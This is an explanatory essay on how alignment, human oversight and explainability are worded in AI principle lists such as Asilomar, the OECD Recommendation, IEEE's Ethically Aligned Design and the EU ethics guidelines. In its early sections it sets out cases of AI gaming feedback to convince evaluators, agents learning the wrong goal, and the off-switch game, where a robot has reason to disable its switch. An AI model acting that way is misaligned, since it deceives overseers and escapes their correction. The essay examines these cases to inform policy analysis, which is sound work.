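# Alignment, human oversight and explainability in broad lists of AI principles, 2016 to 2026

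## The technical terms, the principle lists and the question

Since 2016 governments, expert groups and international bodies have published lists of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). A typical list covers fairness, privacy, accountability and the sharing of economic gains. Many lists also include aims that matter to engineers who work on AI safety, usually called alignment, human oversight and explainability. Alignment means that a system should pursue the goals its makers intend. Human oversight means that people should be able to correct or stop it. Explainability means that people should be able to find out why it did what it did.

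Bundling means putting technical aims such as alignment, human oversight and explainability in one list with social, legal and economic aims, to be adopted as a whole. It may have weakened the technical commitments, or it may have brought them supporters who would never have signed a document about AI safety alone. It may also have mattered little compared with the wording of each clause and the body responsible for carrying it out. Deciding between these possibilities first requires clarifying the three technical terms, because engineers, lawyers and ethicists use them to mean different things.

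### What a principle list is

A principle list sets out several general norms for AI, usually without legal force, and anyone can write one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Its 23 principles cover topics from research funding to superintelligence, and the institute says each had the support of at least 90 percent of the participants at a conference. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, produced the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An expert group from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities worked on the principles, and the OECD's council then adopted the text at a meeting of ministers.

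A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and courts or regulators enforce it. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to follow it. (OECD Decisions, a separate kind of instrument, do bind members.) A technical standard is a specification detailed enough for an engineer or auditor to check a product against. The word "standard" causes some confusion because the OECD describes its Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI and, in the same text, urges governments to promote global technical standards. A national strategy is one government's plan, often with budgets and agencies attached, and it may borrow its principles from a list.

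The Recommendation also bundles its principles explicitly. The principles, which range from inclusive growth to safety, "are complementary and should be considered as a whole".

### Alignment

Technical alignment is the engineering aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend, including in situations absent from its training. This is hard partly because developers have to train a system on some measurable stand-in for what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, gives two examples of what can go wrong. In one experiment, a system given feedback on its answers became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers, because the feedback had rewarded a proxy for correctness. In the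 other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The intended goal was clear enough, but getting the coin and going to that place had led to the same behaviour throughout training, and the agent learned the wrong goal.

In law and ethics, alignment more often means respect for social values. The Asilomar list includes both this sense and the technical one. Principle 10 concerns the goals and behaviour of autonomous systems, and principle 11 calls for compatibility with "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". A system that does exactly what a fraudster intends is technically aligned with its user but clearly violates principle 11. Another system might produce outputs that offend nobody but, like the coin agent, have learned a goal its makers never wanted.

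Engineers have no single settled meaning of "alignment" for policymakers to have blurred. Bengio and colleagues define it by reference to human "intentions, values, or norms", and add that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) collected uses of the word from AI research and found researchers applying it to standards, wants, motives, preferences, expectations and goals, and in some cases to the prevention of human extinction. Technical alignment in the narrow sense is one of these uses, and the one most at risk of being left out of a broad list, since other principles already cover the social sense.

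### Human oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to monitor, correct or stop an AI system. For safety engineers, the difficult part is getting the system to accept this control. A system with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or rewrites the goal, so it has a reason to resist. Corrigibility is the technical term for the absence of such resistance. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls goals corrigible when they "allow changes requested through designated channels", so that people can correct errors and shut the system down.

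*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reduces the problem to two players, a human who can press a robot's off switch and a robot that can disable the switch beforehand. In an invented example, the robot can take an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Acting at once has an expected value of 0, and so does switching itself off. Leaving the switch alone and waiting has an expected value of 5, because a sensible human will stop the bad action and permit the good one. The robot accepts oversight because it is unsure what the human values and can learn this from the human's response.

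If the robot is more confident and puts the odds that the action is good at 90 percent, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 9. Each percentage point of human error lowers the value of waiting by 0.1, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch if the human is wrong more than 10 percent of the time. Good behaviour under oversight therefore depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence, and a clause that only requires an off switch ensures neither.

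Researchers also disagree about how much corrigibility should require. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) traces the idea to Nate Soares and colleagues, whose 2015 definition also requires an agent to refrain from deception and tend to repair broken safety measures. Thornley's later, narrower version requires only that an agent shut down when someone presses the shutdown button and not try to prevent or cause the press. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets two similar conditions and extends the requirement of obedience to any agents the system builds. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage it.

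A lawyer is more likely to picture a person who reviews a decision. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain fully automated decisions, which seems to call for a human who approves each one. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes taking part in each decision from overseeing the system. A clerk who approves every output without checking it is formally part of each decision but provides no meaningful oversight, while someone who monitors a running system, with the preparation and power to intervene, may protect people better without approving anything in advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also distinguishes oversight by scale. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient exercises real-time oversight, and a designer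 who watches many cases for drift and retrains the system exercises systemic oversight.

The engineering requirement differs from all of these legal and organisational requirements because it applies to the machine rather than to people. Even a well-prepared reviewer can do little about a system that conceals its errors, so a law could meet every demand for competent reviewers without addressing the engineers' problem.

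The two meanings are closest in discussions of loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a regulatory text, uses the technical sense. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, the code concerns humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that some definitions of the phrase refer to control and others to oversight.

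### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is the ability to explain to a person, in terms they can understand, why a system produced an output. In law and ethics, the person who matters most is the one affected by the output. Under the OECD's clause 1.3, affected people should receive plain information about the "factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, "where feasible and useful", and anyone adversely affected should receive enough to challenge it. A bank might satisfy this by telling an applicant that her debts were too high for her income and that a smaller loan would have been approved, without explaining how the model works internally.

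Safety engineers often need to know how a model works internally. Interpretability is the study of those workings, and one of its uses is to check what the model has learned to pursue. While the coin stayed in the same place, for example, a record of the coin agent's movements could not show whether it had learned to pursue the coin or the location. An engineer who could read its network might have discovered, before anyone moved the coin, that the movements depended on the location and hardly at all on the coin. Bengio and colleagues include examining internal components among the methods for catching misalignment early in development. Their glossary also uses interpretability to mean explaining individual outputs, since it defines the term as covering a model's inner workings "including why it generated a particular output or decision".

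In the Asilomar list, explanations mostly come after the event. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under principle 8, an autonomous system that takes part in a judicial decision should provide explanations that a competent human authority can audit. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, objected at once that these principles were "much too narrow" because they left out the purpose and means of advanced systems. Neither principle would require a developer to look inside a model before releasing it.

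### Four questions to put to a clause

Comparing clauses from different documents requires a common procedure. Four questions will do most of the work:

1. What must have the property: the AI system, its outputs, or the organisation around it?
2. Who must act?
3. How could an outsider test compliance?
4. Which qualifying phrases, such as "where feasible" or "as appropriate", limit the commitment?

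In this scheme, dilution is a loss of content in any of four ways: the wording makes the object vaguer, names no actor, gives no test, or adds excuses.

Principle 10 of the Asilomar list, on value alignment, is a single sentence about AI systems that are "highly autonomous". It calls for a design under which a system's goals and behaviour can be "assured" to match "human values" for as long as the system operates. This treats alignment as a property of the system's goals as well as its behavior, which is close to how engineers use the term. The phrase "human values" is much less precise. For *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers who had signed the principles. One of them, Stefano Ermon of Stanford, observed that people from different cultures and economic backgrounds will disagree about what those values are. Toby Walsh, another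 AI researcher, wanted to remove "highly" because he thought even a slightly autonomous system should meet the principle.

The sentence doesn't identify a designer, company or regulator who must act, and it includes no test. "Assured" implies that somebody can provide an assurance, but the sentence doesn't specify how or to whom. However, it has no qualifying phrase, whereas Principle 6, on safety, states that systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible".

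Yoshua Bengio, who would later chair the *International AI Safety Report*, told Conn that "assured" might be too strong, since perfect alignment may be impossible, and suggested wording such as "we'll do our best". Under the fourth question, that change would count as dilution. But it would also have described more accurately what anyone knew how to do, and Bengio, a machine-learning researcher, otherwise agreed with the sentence. Soft wording in a broad list is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the list's breadth caused it.

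The answers for the OECD's oversight clause, 1.2(b), follow almost the opposite pattern. Its present wording, from the 2024 revision, recommends that AI actors implement "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The clause names who must act, since the OECD defines AI actors as those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. But it doesn't specify which of them should build the mechanism. It is weaker on what they must do, because oversight appears only as an example, after "such as". An organisation could choose some other safeguard and still claim to comply. The clause also serves the principle on human rights and democratic values, which suggests the legal sense of oversight more than off switches. An auditor could check for a mechanism, but the clause sets no level of performance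 for it to meet.

Two phrases then qualify the safeguards, which should be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". The first allows many exceptions. The second exempts what nobody can yet do, but it also requires more as methods improve.

Oversight in the engineers' sense appears elsewhere in the same document. Clause 1.4(b), under safety, concerns mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This clause is far more specific, but it has no named actor and is qualified by "as appropriate". One list can thus include both technical and social commitments to oversight, in separate clauses with different weaknesses.

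### Three claims and what they predict

Work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports the claim that bundling dilutes technical commitments. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes what he called incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on something without settling the theory behind it or how it applies. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and officials who took no part in the agreement must then work out what that means. Sunstein was more interested in the reverse case, in which people agree on a particular result for different reasons. One person may protect an endangered species for nature's sake, and another because it may yield a medicine.

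Scholars of AI policy later noticed that principle lists mostly consist of abstract agreements, which need not be a fault. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considered such agreements crucial to making constitutions. But principle lists usually lack the courts that usually supply a constitution's missing content. If the dilution claim is right, technical clauses should lose content as a list covers more subjects and gains more signatories, while narrow technical documents from the same years should keep theirs.

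Coalition broadening means gaining signatories, allies or resources that a purely technical commitment would not have attracted. The theory behind it is issue linkage, which Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe as a framework in which countries commit to negotiating two issues jointly instead of one. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most of the publicised cases looked like attempts by countries to carry bargaining power from one area into another. They added mutual gain as a second rationale. Suppose government A values an oversight clause at +3 and a development clause at −1, and government B has the opposite valuations. Each government would block the clause it values at −1 if that clause were proposed alone, but adopting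 both clauses leaves each government better off by 2. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding issues can also reduce or destroy the room for agreement. In this example, adding a third clause that A values at −3 would leave A worse off by 1 overall, so A would leave the negotiation.

The coalition claim fits principle lists imperfectly. A government gives up little by signing a non-binding text, so many signatures are weak evidence that any trade took place. If the claim is right, governments or groups with no earlier interest in alignment or oversight should commit money, staff or votes to those aims after joining, and a narrower text offered to the same parties should attract fewer signatures.

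Both claims treat the breadth of the list as the cause. The remaining claim is that bundling matters less than drafting detail and the body in charge, and a study of a museum gives it some support. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examined how amateur collectors, professional biologists, administrators and a wealthy patron built a zoological research collection at Berkeley without agreeing on what it was for. They cooperated through "boundary objects", which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but still recognisable to everyone. "Human control" seems to work the same way. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared two new online communities concerned with AI agents. People who ran agents themselves discussed human control in terms of permissions, limits and rollback, while a forum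 about a social network for agents discussed it in terms of trust, identity and legitimacy. The data cover about a week of activity and one analyst assigned the themes, so the study illustrates the difference more than it measures it.

Kirk and colleagues point out that "alignment" can stay vague only until somebody has to write instructions for the people who label training data, when choosing values becomes a matter of choosing whose values. The museum faced an equivalent problem, and Star and Griesemer credit its success both to boundary objects and to the director's exacting rules for collecting and describing specimens. The shared objects were loose enough for people with different purposes to take part, and the strict rules made what they brought in usable. By analogy, clauses within a single broad list should fare differently depending on how well they answer the four questions, and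 the same wording should achieve more under a body with staff and powers than under one without. Whether the list is broad or narrow should make little further difference.

These claims can be true together. A list might gain a government's support precisely because a clause had lost its content. Weak text is also not always a sign of bundling, since states negotiating a single technical rule weaken it too when each prefers its own version. Hardly any broad list can be compared with a narrow one of the same authorship and date. Changes between successive drafts of one text, and differences between clauses of one list, are therefore better evidence than the general vagueness of the finished document.

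## 2016 to 2019: alignment enters the Asilomar and IEEE lists

*Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE, and the Asilomar principles were among the first broad lists to include alignment. They appeared in December 2016 and January 2017 respectively, shortly after a US federal research plan had raised AI safety, and the European Union's expert group later drew on both. The Asilomar list survives mainly as a finished text, so the evidence it offers comes mostly from differences between its clauses. IEEE published three versions of its guide between 2016 and 2019, and readers can follow one technical chapter from draft to draft.

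### How the Asilomar principles were written

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlaps. They surveyed the people due to attend the conference and revised the list heavily in response. At the conference, small breakout groups added some principles, reworded others and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version and kept 23 principles that each had the support of at least 90 percent of participants.

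The institute's account doesn't include the rejected versions or their scores. The meeting was partly confidential, and Conn (2017) explains in *Beneficial AI 2017* that the organisers posted only the videos and slides that speakers had approved. The threshold's effect on any particular sentence can therefore only be inferred, though the arithmetic is simple.

In a room of 100 people, 11 objectors can stop a sentence. Suppose one breakout group had proposed that developers must prove, before release, that a system's goals match human values, and another that systems should be designed so that their goals match. If 15 people objected to the first version because they thought such a proof impossible, or worked for companies that would have to supply it, that version would fail even if the other 85 much preferred it. The second might pass with 95 votes and little enthusiasm. The rule favours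 wording that few people will reject, which isn't always the weakest wording, since a sentence that 11 people consider pointless also fails. One easy way to avoid rejection is to leave out who must act. Under principle 5, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and principle 9 describes designers and builders as "stakeholders" with a responsibility, but the clauses on alignment, human control and self-improvement name no developer.

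Under Principle 19, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on AI's abilities, because experts did not agree on how capable it could become. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, told the institute that he agreed with this one as a scientist but that it bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He thought this idea distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for it.

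The attendees were also polled on each principle separately, and each needed 90 percent support. This matters for the coalition claim because issue linkage could not work in such a poll. Alignment evidently had enough support among the attendees without being paired with privacy or shared prosperity, but outsiders who signed afterwards could only endorse the list as a whole.

### Values, control and self-improvement

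Principle 10 covers a system's goals, but only if the system is "highly autonomous". Principle 11 covers the design and operation of every AI system, but its only standard is compatibility with ideals such as dignity and cultural diversity. A program that recommends treatments but leaves the decision to a doctor falls only under principle 11. The list doesn't require anyone to check what goals such a program has learned.

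Principle 2, on research funding, includes among its "thorny questions" which set of values AI should be aligned with. Principle 10 relies on an answer to that question, so the drafters set a requirement while admitting in the same document that nobody could yet specify it. Another question, how to make systems "do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked", is close to a plain description of technical alignment. The drafters listed it as a topic for research grants, which was probably more realistic in 2017 than making it a requirement.

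Under Asilomar principle 16, on human control, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI, in pursuit of goals that people have set. The principle covers only the choice to delegate and does not require anyone to monitor, correct or stop the system afterwards. A manager who deliberately hands all hiring to a program and never looks at the results has complied. The principle therefore falls short of human oversight in both the legal and the engineering sense.

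Principle 22 is firmer. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number, "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Only three of the 23 principles use "must", and two of them (21, on catastrophic risks, and 22) are in the section on longer-term issues. This counts against the view that a broad list always softens its safety clauses. But Principle 22 is strict mostly in its wording, since it specifies no measures. It also leaves out systems that become able to improve themselves without being designed to. And it was easy for most voters to support in early 2017, because it affected nothing they were building at the time.

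### How signatories read the list

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM and the University of Padova, called value alignment "the one closest to my heart". She wanted it to extend to systems that work closely with people, even where "the human is the final decision maker". She told the institute that the person in such a team should be sure that the system works with values "aligned to that person".

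This would extend the principle to the doctor's treatment program and change whose values count. Principle 10 refers to the values of humanity, while Rossi's example needs only those of one identifiable user, whom an auditor could interview, so her broader clause would have been easier to test than the narrow one. Widening a commitment therefore need not make it vaguer, although this change would raise a new difficulty because the doctor and the patient may want different things.

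Other signatories focused more on the engineering problem. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, expected robots to optimise whatever people told them to, and not to revolt. She told Conn that her group's answer was to build agents that remain uncertain about their objectives and treat human input as evidence about them. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* accepts its off switch for the same reason. Yampolskiy pointed out that humanity lacks common values and that even the shared ones change over time. If he is right, systems that are to stay aligned "throughout their operation", in the words of principle 10, must keep up with those changes.

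Some technical people also had a substantive reason to want the social clauses. Yoshua Bengio thought that great inequality makes irresponsible or malicious use of AI more likely, and concluded that "making AI beneficial for all is very central to the safety question". In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed, recalled the inventor Ray Kurzweil saying that even perfect AI would leave the social and political problem of guarding against abuse of its power. On this view, shared prosperity belongs in a safety document whether or not it attracts signatures. The argument applies to misuse, but less to a system that has learned the wrong goal, which would be just as misaligned in an equal society.

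At least some of the vagueness was intentional, and it came before any government had asked for softer language. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, defended the phrase "beneficial intelligence" in principle 1, telling Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He saw this openness as a strength at an early stage.

### California's two resolutions

In 2018 both houses of California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting the 23 principles, with no votes against. Legislators introduced a nearly identical resolution in June 2023. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis for the committee's hearing, the first resolution had more than 60 co-authors in the Assembly, and no organisation had registered support for or opposition to the second.

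Neither resolution required anything of anyone who builds or uses AI. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, contains the text of the 2023 measure and lists it as enacted. In the first operative clause, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. In the second, it directs the chief clerk of the Assembly to send copies of the resolution to its author, which is the only task the document assigns. According to the committee's analysis, the measure is non-fiscal and the principles are not legally binding.

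The same analysis lists four other AI measures from 2023. One would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence in the state's technology department, and another a statutory framework for automated decision tools. Both had stalled in appropriations committees. A third, for a working group on AI, was postponed by its author. Only a bill for an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, with a named department and a deadline of September 2024, was still moving. The comparison is rough because none of the four dealt with alignment, but the legislature was much slower to fund an office or impose a duty than to endorse 23 principles, which it did without dissent.

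Later descriptions of the principles also gave less attention to technical alignment. The sponsor's statement praises them for including "safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability", although none of the 23 is about fair treatment by AI systems, and uses "aligns" only to describe technology that meets high ethical standards. The committee's staff wrote that the measure did not specifically address the existential threat raised in a public statement of May 2023, even though principle 21 mentions "catastrophic or existential risks". Supporters could focus on the principles they already cared about and overlook the others.

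According to the resolution, 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics had signed the principles, along with 3,923 other people from government, industry and academia. More than two thirds of the signatories came from outside the field, as one would expect if the coalition claim is right. But signing required no sacrifice, and in California at least, the official support that followed brought no money or staff for alignment.

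### The critique of the process

The organisers chose Asilomar as a reference to a 1975 conference there, where about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met to agree on safeguards for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Their recommendations became the basis of US funding guidelines the next year. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the AI meeting copied the faults of this model and added new ones. The biologists had dealt with laboratory hazards they understood, and most worked with public money. Blue and Hogan say the AI meeting focused on speculative future dangers and brought together people with a financial interest in the technology. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference, later warned that such self-governance comes too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

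Blue and Hogan make three charges against the process. First, it set an agenda that favoured longtermism, which gives great moral weight to protecting people in the distant future, over addressing harms that AI was already causing. Second, participation was by invitation only, and prominent critics of existing systems, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, did not take part. Third, it strengthened industry's control over how governments would regulate AI.

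The second charge is the hardest to answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* shows that the institute opened web pages for comments on each topic, with moderators and rules of conduct. But the public could comment there only on a text that the attendees had already settled.

The principles tilt towards longer-term issues more than a count of clauses suggests. Only five of the 23 come under that heading, while 13 come under ethics and values, including privacy and explanations in court, but the five contain the two strongest safety verbs. The charge about industry is weaker. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and quoted principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", to argue that developers had fallen short. Blue and Hogan themselves observe that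 a pause conflicts with the industry's pursuit of profit, and they don't identify a law that the principles delayed.

They complain that the principles are vague, but they don't draw the conclusion that wider public involvement wasn't the cause. A selected group, many of them AI researchers, agreed on principle 10, and it still doesn't say who must act or how to test compliance. Involving a wider public might have made the wording vaguer or more precise.

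### Ethically Aligned Design

IEEE, which has more than 400,000 members, worked more openly. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) was a draft written by committees of over a hundred experts and published for comment. It drew more than 200 pages of responses. Version 2, published in December 2017, drew more than 300 pages, which IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces as received. More than a thousand people had taken part by the time the first full edition came out in 2019.

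In the title of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, "aligned" describes design that follows ethics. The 2016 draft calls for technologies that are "aligned to humans in terms of our moral values and ethical principles". The 2019 edition offers guidance for systems that "provably" align with and improve "holistic societal well-being". IEEE Spectrum, the association's magazine, described the values as human rights, well-being and environmental sustainability. The proof was to come from indicators of well-being, which would capture psychological, social and environmental effects that profit and GDP miss. Such indicators may be a good way to judge how a technology affects a society, but they can't show whether a particular system would pursue the right goal in a new situation.

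One committee came closer to the engineers' problem in its chapter on embedding values in the 2016 draft. The chapter gave designers three tasks: identify the norms of the community a system will serve, build them into the system, and evaluate how well the system's norms match the community's. It treated most values as specific to communities and tasks, whereas principle 10 of the Asilomar list refers only to "human values". It also raised the idea of third-party evaluation of a system's value alignment. The 2019 edition kept this chapter.

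In 2016, one of the eight sections of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* covered the safety of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities). Its summary warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that adding safety to such systems later may be difficult. Version 2 kept the chapter, but the summary in IEEE's *Executive Summary* was more guarded. The heading now referred to "Alleged" AGI, and the danger would grow "according to some theories". The new summary was more specific in one respect, stating that some AGI-level designs were likely to be impossible to align with human interests. It used "aligned" in the technical sense rather than the ethical sense of the document's title.

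The contents page of the 2019 edition lists eleven chapters, none of them on AGI. According to the acknowledgements, IEEE could not include the chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality "for timing reasons". The committees were still working, and their chapters might appear in a later edition or elsewhere once IEEE had reviewed and accepted them. A separate note on process says that reviewers considered how mature each chapter was, whether it fitted IEEE's policy statements, and whether IEEE could remain neutral in areas where it might later be active. Any of these could have held up a chapter on superintelligence or weapons, but the timing explanation is more believable because the chapter on extended reality, a much less divisive subject, was left out too.

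Little of the missing chapter's content appears elsewhere in the front matter. The 2019 executive summary calls for effective human control over decisions that nobody should delegate to machines, a line already in Version 2. The summary does not mention systems that become harder to correct as they improve. IEEE had meanwhile started 14 projects for technical standards. The 2019 edition credits other committees with inspiring eight of them and the AGI committee with none, although one project, on fail-safe design, covers a related topic.

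The explainability principle, by contrast, became more demanding. The Version 2 summary called for ensuring that systems "operate in a transparent manner". In 2019 this became "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable", where A/IS stands for autonomous and intelligent systems. The new wording specifies what must be discoverable and has no qualifying phrase. A companion principle on accountability requires an "unambiguous rationale" for every decision, which was more than anyone could then provide for a large neural network. Both changes happened within the same broad document, so breadth alone can't account for them. Transparency also had its own working group, inspired by the General Principles committee, to turn the principle into a standard.

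## 2018 to 2019: the EU ethics guidelines from draft to final text

In June 2018 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019. The draft used the word "alignment" in its technical sense only in a footnote about AI that improves itself. The final text omitted that footnote but kept, in a different form, a requirement that systems behave as intended, which covers part of the same aim. Both versions are public and several participants described the negotiations, so the evidence about who wanted which change is better than for Asilomar.

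### The group and its rules

The group had 52 members. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With lobbying associations included, the count was 26, half the group. They counted only four ethics experts, and ten organisations concerned with consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that industry was too dominant in the group.

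The expert group that wrote the guidelines included members who knew about alignment and were sympathetic to it. Francesca Rossi of IBM had called value alignment the Asilomar principle closest to her heart. Jaan Tallinn, an investor, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Raja Chatila came from the IEEE's ethics initiative.

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Smuha argues that consensus stopped any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views. It also gave a few determined members more power to hold up a sentence that most of their colleagues wanted. Under the 90 percent threshold used at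 Asilomar, a sentence could have passed with five of the 52 members opposed.

### What the consultation changed

Anyone could comment on the draft through an online form for six weeks. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the page that presents the final text. Officials from the member states gave their views at a meeting in January, and the group later published a summary of the criticisms and its response to them.

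The comments had the most effect where they agreed with each other. Many people complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, which might let a company offer good principles instead of complying with the law. Smuha reports that the group responded by appointing a small legal task force to review the text. The draft had defined trustworthy AI by two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that covered both law and ethics. The final text separates law from ethics and says trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust.

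Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Others thought the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" was too narrow, since people in Europe also need protection from systems built elsewhere. These changes mostly made the text more precise, which suggests that adding participants doesn't always make the wording vaguer.

The draft specifically invited comments on artificial general intelligence (AGI) because the group's members could not agree about it. The comments were divided in much the same way, so the group could not use them to settle the matter.

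### From ten requirements to seven

The group merged most of its ten draft requirements and added one. The correspondence is approximate, since some sentences moved separately.

| December 2018 draft | April 2019 final text |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
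| Transparency | Transparency |
| Design for all; non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The first row matters most for oversight. In the December draft, the requirement started from the system's autonomy. A more autonomous system needed more testing and stricter governance, and a footnote set out five levels of autonomy, from programs that respond to inputs in fixed ways to systems that must understand rules and conventions. Human oversight was one way to govern that autonomy, which is presumably why the heading put it in brackets.

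Under the same requirement, systems had to "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", a condition close to technical alignment. For example, supervisors might correct a warehouse robot every few minutes during training and once a month afterwards. The robot may have learned to pack carefully at all times or only while corrections are frequent, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way. The condition, which applied to systems that already existed, required careful packing to continue after corrections became rare.

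The final text merged this requirement with another, which had dealt with manipulative "nudging" and with helping users pursue their own preferences. The European Commission summarises the merged requirement as empowering people to make informed decisions, with oversight through "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-in-command approaches". A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitor the system while it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides when, or whether, to use it. The group added that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. These definitions are more useful to an auditor than anything the draft said about oversight.

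The group also changed the basis of the sliding scale. The draft called for stricter governance as a system's autonomy increased, while the final text requires stricter testing and governance as people's ability to oversee the system decreases. The two scales can lead to different requirements. A simple trading program that places thousands of orders a second has little autonomy in the draft's sense, but nobody can check its orders one by one, so the final text is stricter about it. A sophisticated system with a full-time supervisor needed strict governance under the draft because of its autonomy. Under the final text, having a supervisor lowers the requirements, even if the system can hide its errors from that person.

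Both versions of the group's assessment list, a set of questions for organisations to ask themselves, included a question about a stop button. The final version also covered whether pressing the button would abort the whole process, abort part of it or hand control to a human. Neither version covered whether the system might have a reason to prevent someone from pressing it, which is the problem *The Off-Switch Game* examines.

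The final text dropped the sentence about sparse feedback from the oversight requirement but included a similar idea under technical robustness: systems should reliably behave as intended, including when their operating environment changes or other agents act against them. The agent that ran to the coin's old place would not meet this requirement. In the December draft, the safety requirement was only that a system do what it is supposed to do without causing harm, and the robustness requirement focused on errors, reproducibility and attacks. The final text therefore kept the part of technical alignment that concerned existing systems and arguably strengthened it, although the clause does not use the word "alignment".

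### Explicability

The group took the word "explicability" from AI4People, a project that had published an ethical framework earlier in 2018. Four members of the group, Luciano Floridi, Virginia Dignum, Chatila and Rossi, had helped write the framework. According to the December draft, the project surveyed the principles of an EU ethics advisory body and 36 other principles from sources that included the Asilomar and IEEE lists. It sorted them under four headings from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. It added explicability as a fifth.

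According to a footnote in the draft, the literature normally uses the term "explainability". The draft's term, "explicability", was meant to cover both "intelligibility" and "explainability", and so to capture the need for transparency and for accountability. It therefore covers both how a system works and who is answerable for the way it works.

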